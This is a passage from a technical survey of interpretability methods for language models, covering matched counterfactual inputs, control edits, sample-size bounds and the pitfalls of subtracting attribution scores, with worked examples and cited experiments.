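Both inputs should have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one corresponds to the same position in the other. Subtracting token scores pairs them by position, which makes little sense if the tokens don't line up. A shift in position would also affect the difference in component scores, because a transformer's computation depends on position. Inputs with the same number of words can still differ in their number of tokens, depending on the model's tokenizer. *FishBack* (2026), which studies verb inflections, keeps only pairs whose two forms are both single tokens, such as "run" and "ran".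 *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) compares the two tokenised prompts token by token and excludes any example in which the lengths differ.

Some factors, such as negation, inherently add a token. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) uses pairs such as "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight". It takes activations at the verb and the final full stop, which both sentences contain. However, these tokens are one position later in the negated sentence. Adding a filler of equal length to the other sentence, as in "We will now finish", would restore the alignment but bring the meaning of "now" into the comparison.

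Tuomi checked how much a shift in position matters when comparing real inventors with made-up ones. "Ludvig von Vogelkirche" is seven tokens longer than "Nikola Tesla", so Tuomi also tried an invented name of the same length as Tesla's. The difference between the two runs still pointed to words like "alternating" for Tesla and mostly to fragments of the name for the invented person. Tuomi trusts the *size* of the difference less when lengths are unequal. Attribution differences are sizes, so this check doesn't show that they are reliable for inputs of unequal length.

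The factor also has to matter at the position where the analyst measures the output. *FishBack* uses a passage only if the model's three most likely next tokens all come from the verb forms under study and have a combined probability of at least 0.7. Only a few hundred of the 44,000 to 166,000 passages scanned for each inflection met these criteria.

### Where to change the text and where to read it

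Tuomi gives three further rules, based on the difference between two residual streams. They bear on attribution differences as well, because the one is a sum of the other. Let $h_L$ be the residual stream after layer $L$ at the position being read, and let $d$ be the direction that separates the two candidate answers. Then

$$\langle h_L(x) - h_L(x'),\, d\rangle = \langle \Delta x_0,\, d\rangle + \sum_{c \le L} \Delta s_c ,$$

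where $\Delta x_0$ is the difference between the initial vectors of the two tokens at that position, and the sum runs over the components up to layer $L$. An unwanted difference that shows up on the left must therefore show up in at least one term on the right.

Both inputs should open with the same few words before the change. Tuomi tested this on the hot-dog and cold-dog prompts, with and without a shared opening, and listed the tokens that the difference pointed to most strongly at layer 20. A better reading should rank food words higher. The last column of the table gives each version's cosine similarity with the shared-opening version. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for unrelated ones.

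| First prompt | Second prompt | Best rank of a food word (0 is the top) | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hot dog was | The cold dog was | 3 | 0.85 |
| The hot dog was | the cold dog was | 12 | 0.64 |
| My grandmother said that the hot dog was | My grandmother said that the cold dog was | 0 | 1.00 |

Changing one letter to lower case reduced the similarity from 0.85 to 0.64. Changing "The" to "the" alone produced a difference vector of length 40 or so at this layer, compared with about 68 for the food contrast. Tuomi attributes this effect to the word's position at the start of the prompt. The first token's vector in the residual stream is about twenty times as long as the others (941 against roughly 45 at layer 8), so a difference there is amplified. The comparison doesn't separate position from capitalisation; doing so would require a capitalisation mismatch later in the prompt.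 In either case, giving the prompts the same opening avoids the problem. By layer 24 all three versions gave clear food words, so the problem was limited to earlier layers, but it still matters when scoring components throughout the network.

The token at the position being read should also be the same in both inputs. Tuomi tested this with the sentence "I spent the whole afternoon reading the novel and found it extremely dull" and a version about watching a lecture. When both ended in "dull", the difference at layer 20 gave "literary" on one side and "lectures" on the other. When the lecture sentence ended in "boring" instead, the difference was about ten times as long at layer 1, and word endings such as "ers" and "ly" dominated it. The contrast between the novel and the lecture became readable only from layer 30, near the end of the network.

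The mismatched comparison is the sum of two others. If $h(\text{context}, \text{last word})$ is the residual stream for each sentence, then

$$\begin{aligned} h(\text{novel}, \text{dull}) - h(\text{lecture}, \text{boring}) ={}& \big[h(\text{novel}, \text{dull}) - h(\text{lecture}, \text{dull})\big] \\ &+ \big[h(\text{lecture}, \text{dull}) - h(\text{lecture}, \text{boring})\big] . \end{aligned}$$

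The first bracket is the comparison Tuomi wanted. The second is a swap of synonyms, which changes almost nothing in meaning for a reader but makes a far larger difference in the early layers. Other evidence also suggests that wording has its own effect on a network's activations. For each of 62 words, *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) subtracted the average activation for the word's synonyms from the average for the word itself. The resulting differences were concentrated in a few directions. Removing 20 of these directions, at most 1% of the activation space, cut the measured effect of wording by 37% to 51%.

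Whether the two inputs should also lead to the same *next* token depends on the question. Phi-2 predicts "is" after both "The capital of Japan" and "The currency of Japan". The shared prediction cancels, so the difference at "Japan" shows what the model keeps for later tokens: words about places for the first input and about money for the second. After "is", the predictions differ, and the difference consists of possible answers, such as "Tokyo" and "London" against "yen" and "dollar". Analysts should match the next token to find where a model stores information, but use inputs with different next tokens to find the components that produce an answer, because that difference is the output to be explained.

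The evidence for these rules is weak. Tuomi wrote the pairs by hand, chose the most illustrative of several hundred readings, and judged by eye whether a list of tokens made sense. But following them takes little effort.

### Averaging over several counterfactuals

Even a pair that follows every rule rarely isolates one property. "Hot dog" and "cold dog" differ by only one word, but Tuomi found three properties in the difference. Tuomi measured each property along a direction built from sets of nouns. The edibility direction, for example, was the average for words like "steak" and "sausage" minus the average for words like "rock" and "chair". At layer 20, the hot-dog difference measured +21 along edibility, −20 along being a pet and +15 along temperature.

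Of the three directions, only edibility and pet affected the prediction. Tuomi shifted the cold-dog run towards the hot-dog run along each direction separately, then along edibility and pet together, and measured food's share of the probability on food and animal words. The share was 0.03 with edibility alone, 0.01 with pet alone and 0.98 with both. Temperature, the literal meaning of the word that changed, had no effect, although a component that responded only to temperature would still have differed between the two prompts.

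One remedy is to compare the original with several counterfactual inputs that share the intended difference but vary in the others. Suppose that component $c$'s attribution difference for the $k$-th of $N$ counterfactuals is $f_c + e_{c,k}$, where $f_c$ comes from the factor and $e_{c,k}$ from everything else that changed. The average is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \Delta s_{c,k} = f_c + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} e_{c,k} .$$

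If the incidental parts are independent and average to zero, the last term shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. With five counterfactuals, it would be about 45% as large as with one.

Tuomi compared "hot dog" with five counterfactuals ("cold", "angry", "old", "pet" and "stray" dog) and averaged the differences. In Phi-2, the five differences were already similar, with pairwise cosines of 0.72 to 0.84 at the word "dog". Averaging helped most in other models. In Pythia-1.4B, the highest-ranked food word at "dog" was at rank 17 with the single hot–cold pair and at rank 3 with the average. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, it rose from rank 60 to rank 20, still too low to read easily. A classifier trained on the activations could tell the two meanings apart almost perfectly in both models, so the activations contained the information even when a single pair didn't reveal it.

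Averaging can't remove a difference that all the counterfactuals share. All five of Tuomi's counterfactuals are animals and a hot dog is not, so the average still mixes "is food" with "is not an animal". Separating the two would require a counterfactual that is neither food nor an animal, such as "hot rock".

When no good counterfactual exists, an analyst can subtract the average over many unrelated texts of the same length. Tuomi did this with 100 English sentences. Food words appeared only from layer 24, whereas with the matched pair, they had appeared from layer 8. The average removes only what most English sentences share, so everything specific to this sentence remains.

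### Why an edit is a compound treatment

Every counterfactual input is also an edited text, whatever words the editor chooses. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) argues that this undermines many published findings about bias in language models. An editor can change a patient's gender in a medical text by replacing "male" with "female" or by swapping every pronoun. Each way also changes word frequencies, grammatical links and other features of the text. In causal inference, such an edit is called a *compound treatment* because it bundles the factor with the wording that expresses it. "The effect of gender on the output" has a single value only if every way of making the change has the same effect, an assumption called *treatment variation irrelevance*.

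Researchers can define the edit so narrowly that different versions of it no longer matter, show that the effect is stable across versions, or estimate an average over versions. Yang and colleagues take the last approach. They test whether an edit to the factor changes the output more than a harmless paraphrase does.

The paraphrase has to change about as many tokens as the edit. When Yang and colleagues paraphrased 5% of a text's tokens, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer to one medical question in 6% of cases, and when they paraphrased 60%, it did so in 14%. They therefore counted the tokens that each gender swap changed and had GPT-5.2 write a paraphrase that changed nearly the same share. In one 58-token message, the swap changed a single token, and the paraphrase replaced "somewhat" with "fairly".

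On 919 diagnosis questions from the MedQA benchmark, chosen so that gender should not matter, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model changed its answer after 14.9% of gender swaps and 14.1% of paraphrases. The difference was not statistically significant. A 70-billion-parameter model changed its answer less often, after 7.4% of gender swaps and 6.0% of paraphrases, but the difference between the two edits was significant. The larger model therefore seems to respond to gender itself, though most of its changed answers would be expected from any edit of that size.

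Yang and colleagues then revisited MedPerturb, which had reported that language models respond to gender and writing style when deciding how to treat patients. They ran 120 tests, covering four kinds of edit, three questions, five measures of change and two models. Only five showed a larger effect than paraphrasing. All five involved the smaller model and a "colorful" style full of exclamations and emphasis, and none involved gender.

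To check whether the method rejects nearly everything because it is too strict, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?". The smaller model changed its answer in 87% of cases, 84 percentage points more than after a paraphrase. The method also detected a subtler effect in Bias-in-Bios, a set of short professional biographies. Changing a biography's gender to female lowered the log-odds that Qwen3-32B gave to "professor" over "nurse" by about 0.5. These log-odds had a standard deviation of 15 to 20, so the shift rarely changed the answer, and the swap produced only 0.7 percentage points more changed answers than a paraphrase. The shift was still easy to detect because it went in the same direction across 4,472 biographies.

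The size of an effect therefore doesn't show whether it is real. On DiscrimEval, which tests decisions such as granting a loan, raw differences between demographic groups reached a full unit of log-odds, twice the shift in Bias-in-Bios, but none could be distinguished from the effect of a paraphrase. However, DiscrimEval has only 70 scenarios and MedPerturb only 100 patient descriptions, so tests on either could have missed modest effects. Paraphrases may also change the meaning slightly, which makes real effects harder to detect. An effect may therefore exist even if the test can't distinguish it from the effect of rewording.

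### Control edits for attribution scores

Rewording affects attribution scores too. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) scores how much each turn of a conversation contributed to an unsafe answer. Paraphrasing the user's turns changed the ranking of the turns considerably. The average rank correlation with the original scores was 0.419, where 1 would mean the same order. Some of the attribution difference between an original and an edited input will therefore come from this sensitivity to wording.

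The natural correction is a *difference of differences*. Let $x'$ be the original input $x$ with the factor changed, and $x''$ the original with a control edit of similar size. Subtract the control edit's attribution difference from the factor edit's:

$$D_c = \big[s_c(x) - s_c(x')\big] - \big[s_c(x) - s_c(x'')\big] = s_c(x'') - s_c(x') .$$

Suppose a head scores 0.9 on the original, 0.5 after the factor edit and 0.7 after the control edit. The factor edit lowers the score by 0.4 and the control edit lowers it by 0.2, which leaves a difference of 0.2 for the factor. The original's score cancels in this subtraction, so the correction compares two edited inputs, only one of which has the factor changed.

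To see what this assumes, write $s_c(x') = s_c(x) - f_c + e'$ and $s_c(x'') = s_c(x) + e''$, where $f_c$ is the factor's contribution and $e'$ and $e''$ are the side effects of the two edits. Then $D_c = f_c + e'' - e'$. On average, $D_c$ equals $f_c$ if the two edits have the same average side effect and side effects add to the factor's contribution without depending on the factor's value.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, rely on similar assumptions to study reward models, which score the quality of a text. They have a language model rewrite each text to change one attribute, then rewrite the result to change it back. They compare the two rewrites and leave out the original. The second rewrite is a good control edit because both rewrites reflect the language model's tendencies.

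Reber and colleagues added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then estimated how much beginning with a vowel affects the reward. The true effect should be close to zero. One such review scored −7.6. Rewritten to begin with a consonant, it scored −5.6, because the rewriter had also corrected the typos. Rewritten again to begin with a vowel, it still scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives a false effect of −2.0, while comparing the two rewrites gives 0. Across the whole dataset, the error in the single-rewrite estimate grew with the number of typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

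Applying the difference of differences to a component's attribution scores is an extension of this work. Yang and colleagues tested model outputs, and Reber and colleagues tested rewards and a sentiment classifier. Additivity is also harder to justify inside a network, where a head's response to gender may depend on how the sentence is phrased. An analyst can check it by paraphrasing both members of the pair. If $p(x)$ and $p(x')$ are paraphrases of the original and counterfactual inputs, made in the same way, then

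$$I_c = \big[s_c(x) - s_c(x')\big] - \big[s_c(p(x)) - s_c(p(x'))\big]$$

should be close to zero. A large value means that the factor's apparent effect on that component depends on the wording, and a single number for it would be misleading.

The work on components that comes closest to this correction edits a network's internal state instead of its input. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) takes each attention head's score and subtracts the average score under two random edits of the same size. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) points out that a control edit that changes the same number of units can still be too weak, because some units write more into the residual stream than others. A weak control inflates the apparent effect, so the paper matches the size of the change item by item. Friedman and Song also use a control, a null floor that compares changes with those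 on unrelated facts, but they use it as a threshold instead of subtracting it.

Subtraction removes only consistent side effects. If rewording raises a head's score on some prompts and lowers it on others, so that the side effects average zero, subtracting them only adds noise. If $e'$ and $e''$ are independent and each has variance $\tau^2$, the noise variance rises from $\tau^2$ to $2\tau^2$. For inconsistent effects, it is better to compare sizes by testing whether $|s_c(x) - s_c(x')|$ is larger on average than $|s_c(x) - s_c(x'')|$. Both comparisons are worth making because they detect different effects. The shift in Bias-in-Bios was small but consistent, and signed differences showed its direction. A head that responds strongly to the factor but in opposite directions on different prompts would show up only in the sizes.

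### How many pairs are needed

One pair shows how a component responds to one edit of one text. To find the components that respond to a factor in general, an analyst averages attribution differences over many pairs and ranks the components by their averages. Li and colleagues derived a bound on the error in these averages.

Suppose the analyst has $n$ independent matched pairs and a set $H$ of attention heads. For each head, the attribution difference varies from pair to pair around its true mean. Assume that it does so no more widely than a normal distribution with standard deviation $\nu$ (statisticians call such a variable sub-Gaussian). For a single head, the probability that the average is off by more than $u$ is then at most $2\exp(-nu^2/2\nu^2)$. The probability that this happens to *any* head is at most $|H|$ times as large. Setting that total equal to $\delta$ and solving for $u$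 shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every head's error is at most

$$\eta = \nu\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2|H|/\delta)}{n}} .$$

Pythia-410M has 384 heads. With $\delta = 0.05$, $\nu = 0.1$ and $n = 100$, the logarithm is $\ln(15{,}360) \approx 9.64$, and

$$\eta = 0.1 \times \sqrt{\frac{19.28}{100}} \approx 0.044 .$$

The averages for all 384 heads are therefore within 0.044 of their true values, with at least 95% probability. But one head's average may be too low by 0.044 while another's is too high by the same amount. We can be sure of identifying the ten heads with the largest differences, in either direction, only if the true gap between the tenth and the eleventh exceeds $2\eta$, or about 0.088. The order within the ten can still be wrong.

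The number of heads has little effect on the error because it appears only inside a logarithm. Scoring ten times as many components would raise the error from 0.044 to 0.049. Halving the error, however, takes four times as many pairs, and separating two heads that differ by 0.02 would take more than 1,900 pairs. If using a difference of differences doubles the variance, it also doubles the number of pairs needed for the same error.

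The analyst has to estimate $\nu$ from the data, so in practice the bound is more a guide to sample size than a guarantee. The true error is usually smaller than the bound, because the derivation allows for the worst case, in which errors on different heads never coincide.

The pairs must be independent, so repeated runs of one pair count only once. A network without randomness gives the same scores every time it runs on the same input, so 100 runs of one pair contain no more information than a single run. The bound then applies with $n = 1$, and the error is 0.44 instead of 0.044. In Li and colleagues' evidence-count experiments, three of the four symbol orderings allow only one prompt for each count, so the perfect agreement between repeated runs is not evidence about other prompts.

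Filling one template with different names is a less obvious version of the same problem. A hundred such pairs can give a precise average for that template, but they cover only one way a sentence might express the factor. To generalize about the factor, the analyst has to vary the templates as well as the names.

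## Subtracting two sets of scores

Subtracting the scores of matched pairs is easy, but the result can mislead because a word that is the same in both inputs can receive as much credit as the word that changed.

### The procedure

1. Choose one output measure, such as the logit difference between two fixed answers, and one baseline if the method needs it. Use the same ones for every input.
2. Run the attribution method on the original input and on the counterfactual input.
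3. Match each score with the score of the same head, neuron or token position in the other run.
4. Subtract the counterfactual score from the original score.
5. Repeat this for every matched pair and average each component's differences.

A comparison can easily break the first rule by accident if the measure or baseline depends on the model's own output. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies integrated gradients to models that write by filling in masked tokens over several steps. By default, the method measures the model's commitment to the text it has produced so far, and the baseline is the model's activations for that text without the prompt. If two prompts lead to different texts, both the measure and the baseline differ. The paper also offers a version that scores the same fixed string for all prompts. This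 version is better for comparisons, but the baselines match only if the partial texts do.

Matching tokens takes care when the edit inserts a word. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compares questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" by skipping the inserted word and pairing the remaining tokens. An analyst who does this with token scores should still report the score of "not", because it accounts for part of the output.

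For direct logit attribution, the difference for component $c$ is

$$\Delta s_c = \langle v_c(x), d\rangle - \langle v_c(x'), d\rangle = \langle v_c(x) - v_c(x'),\, d\rangle .$$

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) applies this subtraction to reward models, which compute their score by projecting the final residual stream onto one learned direction. The software scores each layer's attention and MLP outputs along that direction for a preferred answer and a rejected one, then reports the signed difference. The direction is part of the model, so the output measure is the same for both answers.

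For gradient times input, the difference for feature $i$ is

$$\Delta A_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i} - x'_i\,\frac{\partial F(x')}{\partial x'_i} ,$$

and for integrated gradients from a fixed baseline $\bar{x}$ it is

$$\Delta A_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\,G_i(x) - (x'_i - \bar{x}_i)\,G_i(x') ,$$

where $G_i(x)$ is feature $i$'s average slope along the path from $\bar{x}$ to $x$. In a language model, the features are the individual numbers in each token's vector, and a token's score is the sum over its numbers.

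Averaging the score differences across pairs of inputs gives the same estimate as subtracting the two average scores. Using matched pairs rather than unrelated inputs makes that estimate less noisy, because whatever the two inputs share cancels. Li and colleagues score a group of heads by adding up the heads' average differences.

### The differences add up to the change in output

For a method that satisfies completeness, subtracting the summed scores of the two inputs gives

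$$\sum_i \Delta A_i = \big[F(x) - F(\bar{x})\big] - \big[F(x') - F(\bar{x})\big] = F(x) - F(x') .$$

When both inputs use the same baseline, it cancels out of the total. If the analyst uses a different baseline $\bar{x}'$ for the counterfactual input, the total also contains $F(\bar{x}') - F(\bar{x})$, which reflects the choice of baselines and not the edit. Direct logit attribution has the same sum property if the sum includes the token's initial vector and each run's scores are divided by that run's own normalisation scale.

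*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) uses such a sum to study how the language model Qwen3-4B labels sentences. Each prompt contained twelve sentences labelled with arbitrary words such as "foo" and "bar", followed by a new sentence to label. The paper measures the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label, in nats (units of the natural logarithm). Flipping the class in the prompt lowered this measure by 1.33 nats. Attention in layers 30–35 accounted for 1.12 of the fall and attention in layers 21–29 for 0.36, while the late MLPs contributed −0.25, which made the fall smaller. The remaining 0.10 came from the rest of the network. On single prompts, the sum of all the contributions differed from the model's own output by only 0.045 nats on average.

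Even so, the shares don't show where the change originated. Many heads in layers 21–29 read the labels in the examples and pass them to later layers, which write most of the answer. All the attention in these layers directly wrote only 27% of the change, but on similar prompts with six examples, patching twenty of the label-reading heads reproduced about 60% of the effect of a class flip. Direct logit attribution credits the last component to write something, as Gao and Gao point out, whereas patching credits its source.

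Completeness fixes the total but not how it is shared among the inputs, as the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ showed. This matters because, as *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves, methods that are both complete and linear, including integrated gradients, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves when the model class is as flexible as neural networks. The paper recommends defining the question precisely, after which running the model on many inputs can work better than attribution.

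### A product with one changed input

A two-variable model shows how subtraction can give the wrong shares. Let $y = x_1 x_2$, with original input $(3, 2)$ and counterfactual input $(1, 2)$. Only $x_1$ differs, and the output falls from 6 to 2.

The slope with respect to each variable is the value of the other. Gradient times input therefore gives each variable the full product, 6 on the original and 2 on the counterfactual. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero averages each slope along the path from zero to the input, which halves it, so each variable gets half the product.

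| Method | Input | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | Original | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| | Counterfactual | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| | **Difference** | **4** | **4** | **8** |
| Integrated gradients | Original | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| | Counterfactual | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| | **Difference** | **2** | **2** | **4** |

With gradient times input, the differences add up to 8, twice the actual change of 4, because the method assigns the whole product to each variable. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) avoids this double counting in a related method by splitting the backward signal equally between the two branches of a product. Doing the same here would give the integrated gradients scores, whose differences add up to 4.

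Correcting the sum doesn't fix a larger problem. Both methods give $x_2$ as much credit for the change as $x_1$, even though $x_2$ is 2 in both inputs.

### Activation change and sensitivity change

Both methods compute a score of the form $g \cdot a$. Here $a$ is the activation, measured from the baseline if there is one, and $g$ is the output's sensitivity to it. For gradient times input, $g$ is the slope at the input, and for integrated gradients it is the average slope along the path. If $\Delta$ means original minus counterfactual and the means are taken over the two runs, then

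$$\Delta(g a) = \operatorname{mean}(g)\,\Delta a + \operatorname{mean}(a)\,\Delta g .$$

To check this, write the right-hand side out in full, with primes for the counterfactual run:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(g+g')(a-a') + \tfrac{1}{2}(a+a')(g-g') = g a - g' a' .$$

A score can therefore change because the activation changed or because the output became more or less sensitive to it. In the product example, each variable's score changes for only one of these reasons.

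| Method | Variable | Activation term | Sensitivity term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | $x_1$ | $2 \times 2 = 4$ | $2 \times 0 = 0$ |
| | $x_2$ | $2 \times 0 = 0$ | $2 \times 2 = 4$ |
| Integrated gradients | $x_1$ | $1 \times 2 = 2$ | $2 \times 0 = 0$ |
| | $x_2$ | $1 \times 0 = 0$ | $2 \times 1 = 2$ |

The variable $x_2$ gets credit because the output depends on it more strongly when $x_1$ is 3 than when $x_1$ is 1.

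Deleting the sensitivity term does not work in general. For gradient times input, it leaves 4 and 0, which is the intuitive answer, but this is exact only because the output is a simple product. For integrated gradients, it leaves 2 and 0, which accounts for only half the change, because the scores add up to the full change only when both terms are included. Attributing the change along a path between the two inputs gives 4 and 0, which accounts for the full change.

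If the activation and the sensitivity both change, the size of each term depends on a convention. Suppose $a$ is 3 on the original and 1 on the counterfactual, while $g$ is 2 and 1. The score differs by 5, and the identity divides this into 3 for the activation and 2 for the sensitivity. Starting from the counterfactual and changing the activation first would give 2 and 3, while changing the sensitivity first would give 4 and 1. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same choice inside attention, where the output is a product of attention weights and value vectors, the information each token offers. It uses the means of the two runs, which give both orders equal weight, but also shows that a split based on one order is equally exact.

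An unedited token has the same input vector in both runs, so its entire attribution difference comes from the sensitivity term. If the edit replaces one word in a 50-token prompt, the differences for the other 49 tokens reflect only changes in how the model uses those tokens.

In direct logit attribution, by contrast, the sensitivity is the answer direction $d$, which is the same in both runs. The difference between the scores therefore comes only from the change in the component's output, apart from any difference in normalisation scale. Switching the measure between runs, as in the earlier "Mary" and "John" example, reverses $d$, so the difference again includes a term for the change in sensitivity.

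### When the sensitivity term helps and when it misleads

The sensitivity term helps find what the factor interacts with. For example, the word "reliable" appears in both "The service was always reliable" and "The service was never reliable", but it should count in favour of a good rating in the first and against it in the second, and an analyst studying negation would want to see that change.

Yoon and colleagues found a case like this inside Gemma 3-12B. They intervened separately on attention weights and value vectors, and found that the effect of negation through words such as "Spain" came mainly from the weights. In one head, attention to these words fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model correctly gave a different answer, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it wrongly repeated the original answer. Comparing only the activations at "Spain" would have missed this change in attention.

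A large change in sensitivity can have a small effect on the output. Restoring what that head took from these words raised the log-probability of the original answer by only 0.129 nats, compared with 3.44 nats for restoring the complete outputs of five heads.

The sensitivity term is misleading when identifying which components *carry* information about the factor. A head near the start of the network can produce the same output in both runs but receive a large attribution difference because a later component uses that output differently. Computing the two terms separately distinguishes such a head from one whose own output changed.

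In an extreme case, subtraction gives the changed input no credit at all. Dejl, Ayoobi and colleagues (2023), in *CAFE*, discuss a network that outputs 1 if two binary inputs agree and 0 if they differ. One such network is

$$F(x_1, x_2) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) .$$

With $(0,0)$ as the baseline, integrated gradients gives both variables a score of 0 at $(1,1)$, because the output stays at 1 along the path. At $(0,1)$, it gives 0 to $x_1$ and −1 to $x_2$. Subtracting the scores at $(0,1)$ from those at $(1,1)$ gives 0 for $x_1$, the only variable that changed, and 1 for $x_2$. These differences correctly sum to 1, the change in output. The difference for $x_1$ is 0 because its activation term of $\tfrac{1}{2}$ and its sensitivity term of $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ cancel.

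### Linear models

None of this happens in a linear model, $F(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$. The sensitivity to feature $i$ is always $w_i$, so the sensitivity term is zero. Gradient times input scores the feature $w_i x_i$, and integrated gradients scores it $w_i(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$. After subtraction both become

$$\Delta A_i = w_i (x_i - x'_i) .$$

An unchanged feature gets a difference of zero, and the choice of baseline no longer matters. For gradient times input, the differences also add up to the change in output, even though the scores on a single input leave out the constant $b$.

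If gradient times input and integrated gradients from zero give different results for a matched pair, the model is not behaving linearly. Agreement is weaker evidence of linearity, because the two methods always agree in a ReLU network without bias terms, where the slope stays constant along a straight line from zero. The slopes can still differ between the original and counterfactual inputs, so both methods can credit a feature that didn't change.

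### Raw activations

Some analyses skip attribution and subtract the activations. This gives $\Delta a$ but not the sensitivity, which would show whether the change affects the output. A neuron that rises from 1 to 11 looks more important than one that rises from 1 to 2, even if the output does not depend on the first and has a slope of 3 with respect to the second. Tuomi's temperature direction is a real example, since it had no effect on the prediction.

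Yoon and colleagues tested a raw difference by averaging the change that negation causes in the residual stream at the last token, then subtracting that average from the model's state on negated questions. In Gemma 3-12B, doing this at layer 24 raised the share of cases in which the model gave its original answer from 4.6% to 41.8%. In Llama 3.1-8B, the activation difference alone couldn't have shown which layer mattered. Subtracting the average at layer 24 left the share essentially unchanged, at 19.7% compared with 19.6%, but subtracting it at layer 14, on a separate selection of questions, moved the preference between the two answers 21% of the way back to its original value.

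Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, compared activation and attribution as ways to find language-specific neurons in Llama 2-7B. An existing method, LAPE, selects neurons by how often they activate in each language. Le and Li instead selected neurons whose LRP scores were unusually concentrated in a few extreme values for one language. They then set the selected neurons to zero and tested the model in Vietnamese.

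| Neurons set to zero | Accuracy in Vietnamese |
|---|---|
| None | 37.2% |
| Vietnamese neurons chosen by activation | 38.3% |
| Same number chosen at random | 36.0% |
| Vietnamese neurons chosen by LRP scores | 22.3% |

The neurons chosen by activation were evidently not needed for the task. Those chosen by LRP were, but they weren't specific to Vietnamese, since removing them also lowered accuracy in English from 45.8% to 35.2%. For Chinese, removing the neurons chosen by LRP lowered accuracy less than removing random neurons did, to 33.1% compared with 31.7%. The experiment supports taking the output into account, but it doesn't test subtraction, because Le and Li compared the shapes of the score distributions instead of subtracting the scores.

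### Absolute values

As with contrasts between two answers, taking absolute values before subtracting discards the direction of each contribution. If a component scores 2 on the original and −2 on the counterfactual, its attribution difference is 4, but the difference between the absolute values is 0, which hides the component's switch from supporting an answer to opposing it equally strongly. If the scores are −1 and −3, the true difference is 2, but the difference between the absolute values is −2, which has the wrong sign. The differences also no longer add up to the change in output.

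An analyst who wants to rank components by size should subtract first and then take the absolute value, as Li and colleagues do with their averaged differences.

Even a signed score can hide a change if it combines opposing effects. Suppose a token contributes 5 to an answer through one route and −5 through another on the original input, and 1 and −1 on the counterfactual. Its total score is zero on both inputs, so the attribution difference is also zero. Dejl and colleagues keep positive and negative contributions separate for this reason. In their example of a network that checks whether two inputs agree, their method can give each input separate scores of +1 and −1 at $(1,1)$, where integrated gradients gives a single score of zero. Subtracting the positive and negative scores separately would reveal changes that cancel in the total.

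## Attributing the change between the two runs directly

Subtraction can credit an unchanged word because each run's scores start from a separate baseline, such as a vector of zeros, that has nothing to do with the comparison. An analyst can avoid this by using the counterfactual run as the baseline and attributing the change in output, $F(x) - F(x')$, in a single calculation. Each input feature's score then has the form

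$$C_i = (x_i - x'_i)\, m_i ,$$

where $m_i$ measures how strongly the output depends on feature $i$. A feature that is the same in both inputs scores zero, whatever the value of $m_i$. In the earlier example of $x_1 x_2$ with only $x_1$ changed, the whole change therefore goes to $x_1$. The approach also fixes the example of the network that outputs 1 when its two inputs agree. Subtracting integrated gradients scores gave 0 to the only input that changed, whereas integrating from $(0,1)$ to $(1,1)$ gives it the full change of 1.

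These methods differ mainly in how they calculate $m_i$. They all give similar answers if the model is nearly linear between the two runs. Their answers differ when the change is large or when several quantities that multiply each other change at once.

### Counterfactual images as baselines

The idea has an early form in image classification. Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues (2021), in *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals*, trained a generative network to turn an image of one class into a similar image of another class. They kept a generated image only if the classifier gave the new class a high enough probability, usually at least 0.8. They then adapted several existing attribution methods to compare the real image with the generated one instead of with a blank picture. For gradient times input, the adapted score is

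$$\Big| (x'_i - x_i)\, \frac{\partial f_j(x')}{\partial x_i} \Big| ,$$

where $f_j$ is the classifier's output for the counterfactual image's class. The absolute value discards the direction of each pixel's effect, but their version of integrated gradients keeps it.

The paired images can also be used to test the scores. Eckstein and colleagues copied the highest-scoring regions of the real image into the generated one and measured how far the classifier's output moved back towards the original class. If the scores are good, copying a small region causes a large shift. Blanking out pixels is harder to interpret, since the classifier's output may fall only because the picture no longer resembles its training data. The adapted methods did better than the ordinary ones on handwritten digits, an artificial dataset and a set of biological images that human experts can't classify. But a generative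 network may change more of the image than is needed to change the classification, and anything it changes can receive a score.

### Attribution patching

In language models, the main method of this kind is *attribution patching*, which Nanda introduced as a fast approximation to activation patching. Activation patching, the kind of patching described earlier, needs a separate forward pass for every component. Attribution patching uses the slope to estimate what would happen if a component's activation from the original run replaced its value in the counterfactual run:

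$$y\big(x' \mid \mathrm{do}(a_c = a_c(x))\big) - y(x') \;\approx\; \big(a_c(x) - a_c(x')\big) \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_c}\bigg|_{x'} .$$

Here $a_c$ is the activation of component $c$, and the dot multiplies matching entries and adds the products. One forward pass on each input gives the activations, and one backward pass on the counterfactual input gives the gradients for every component.

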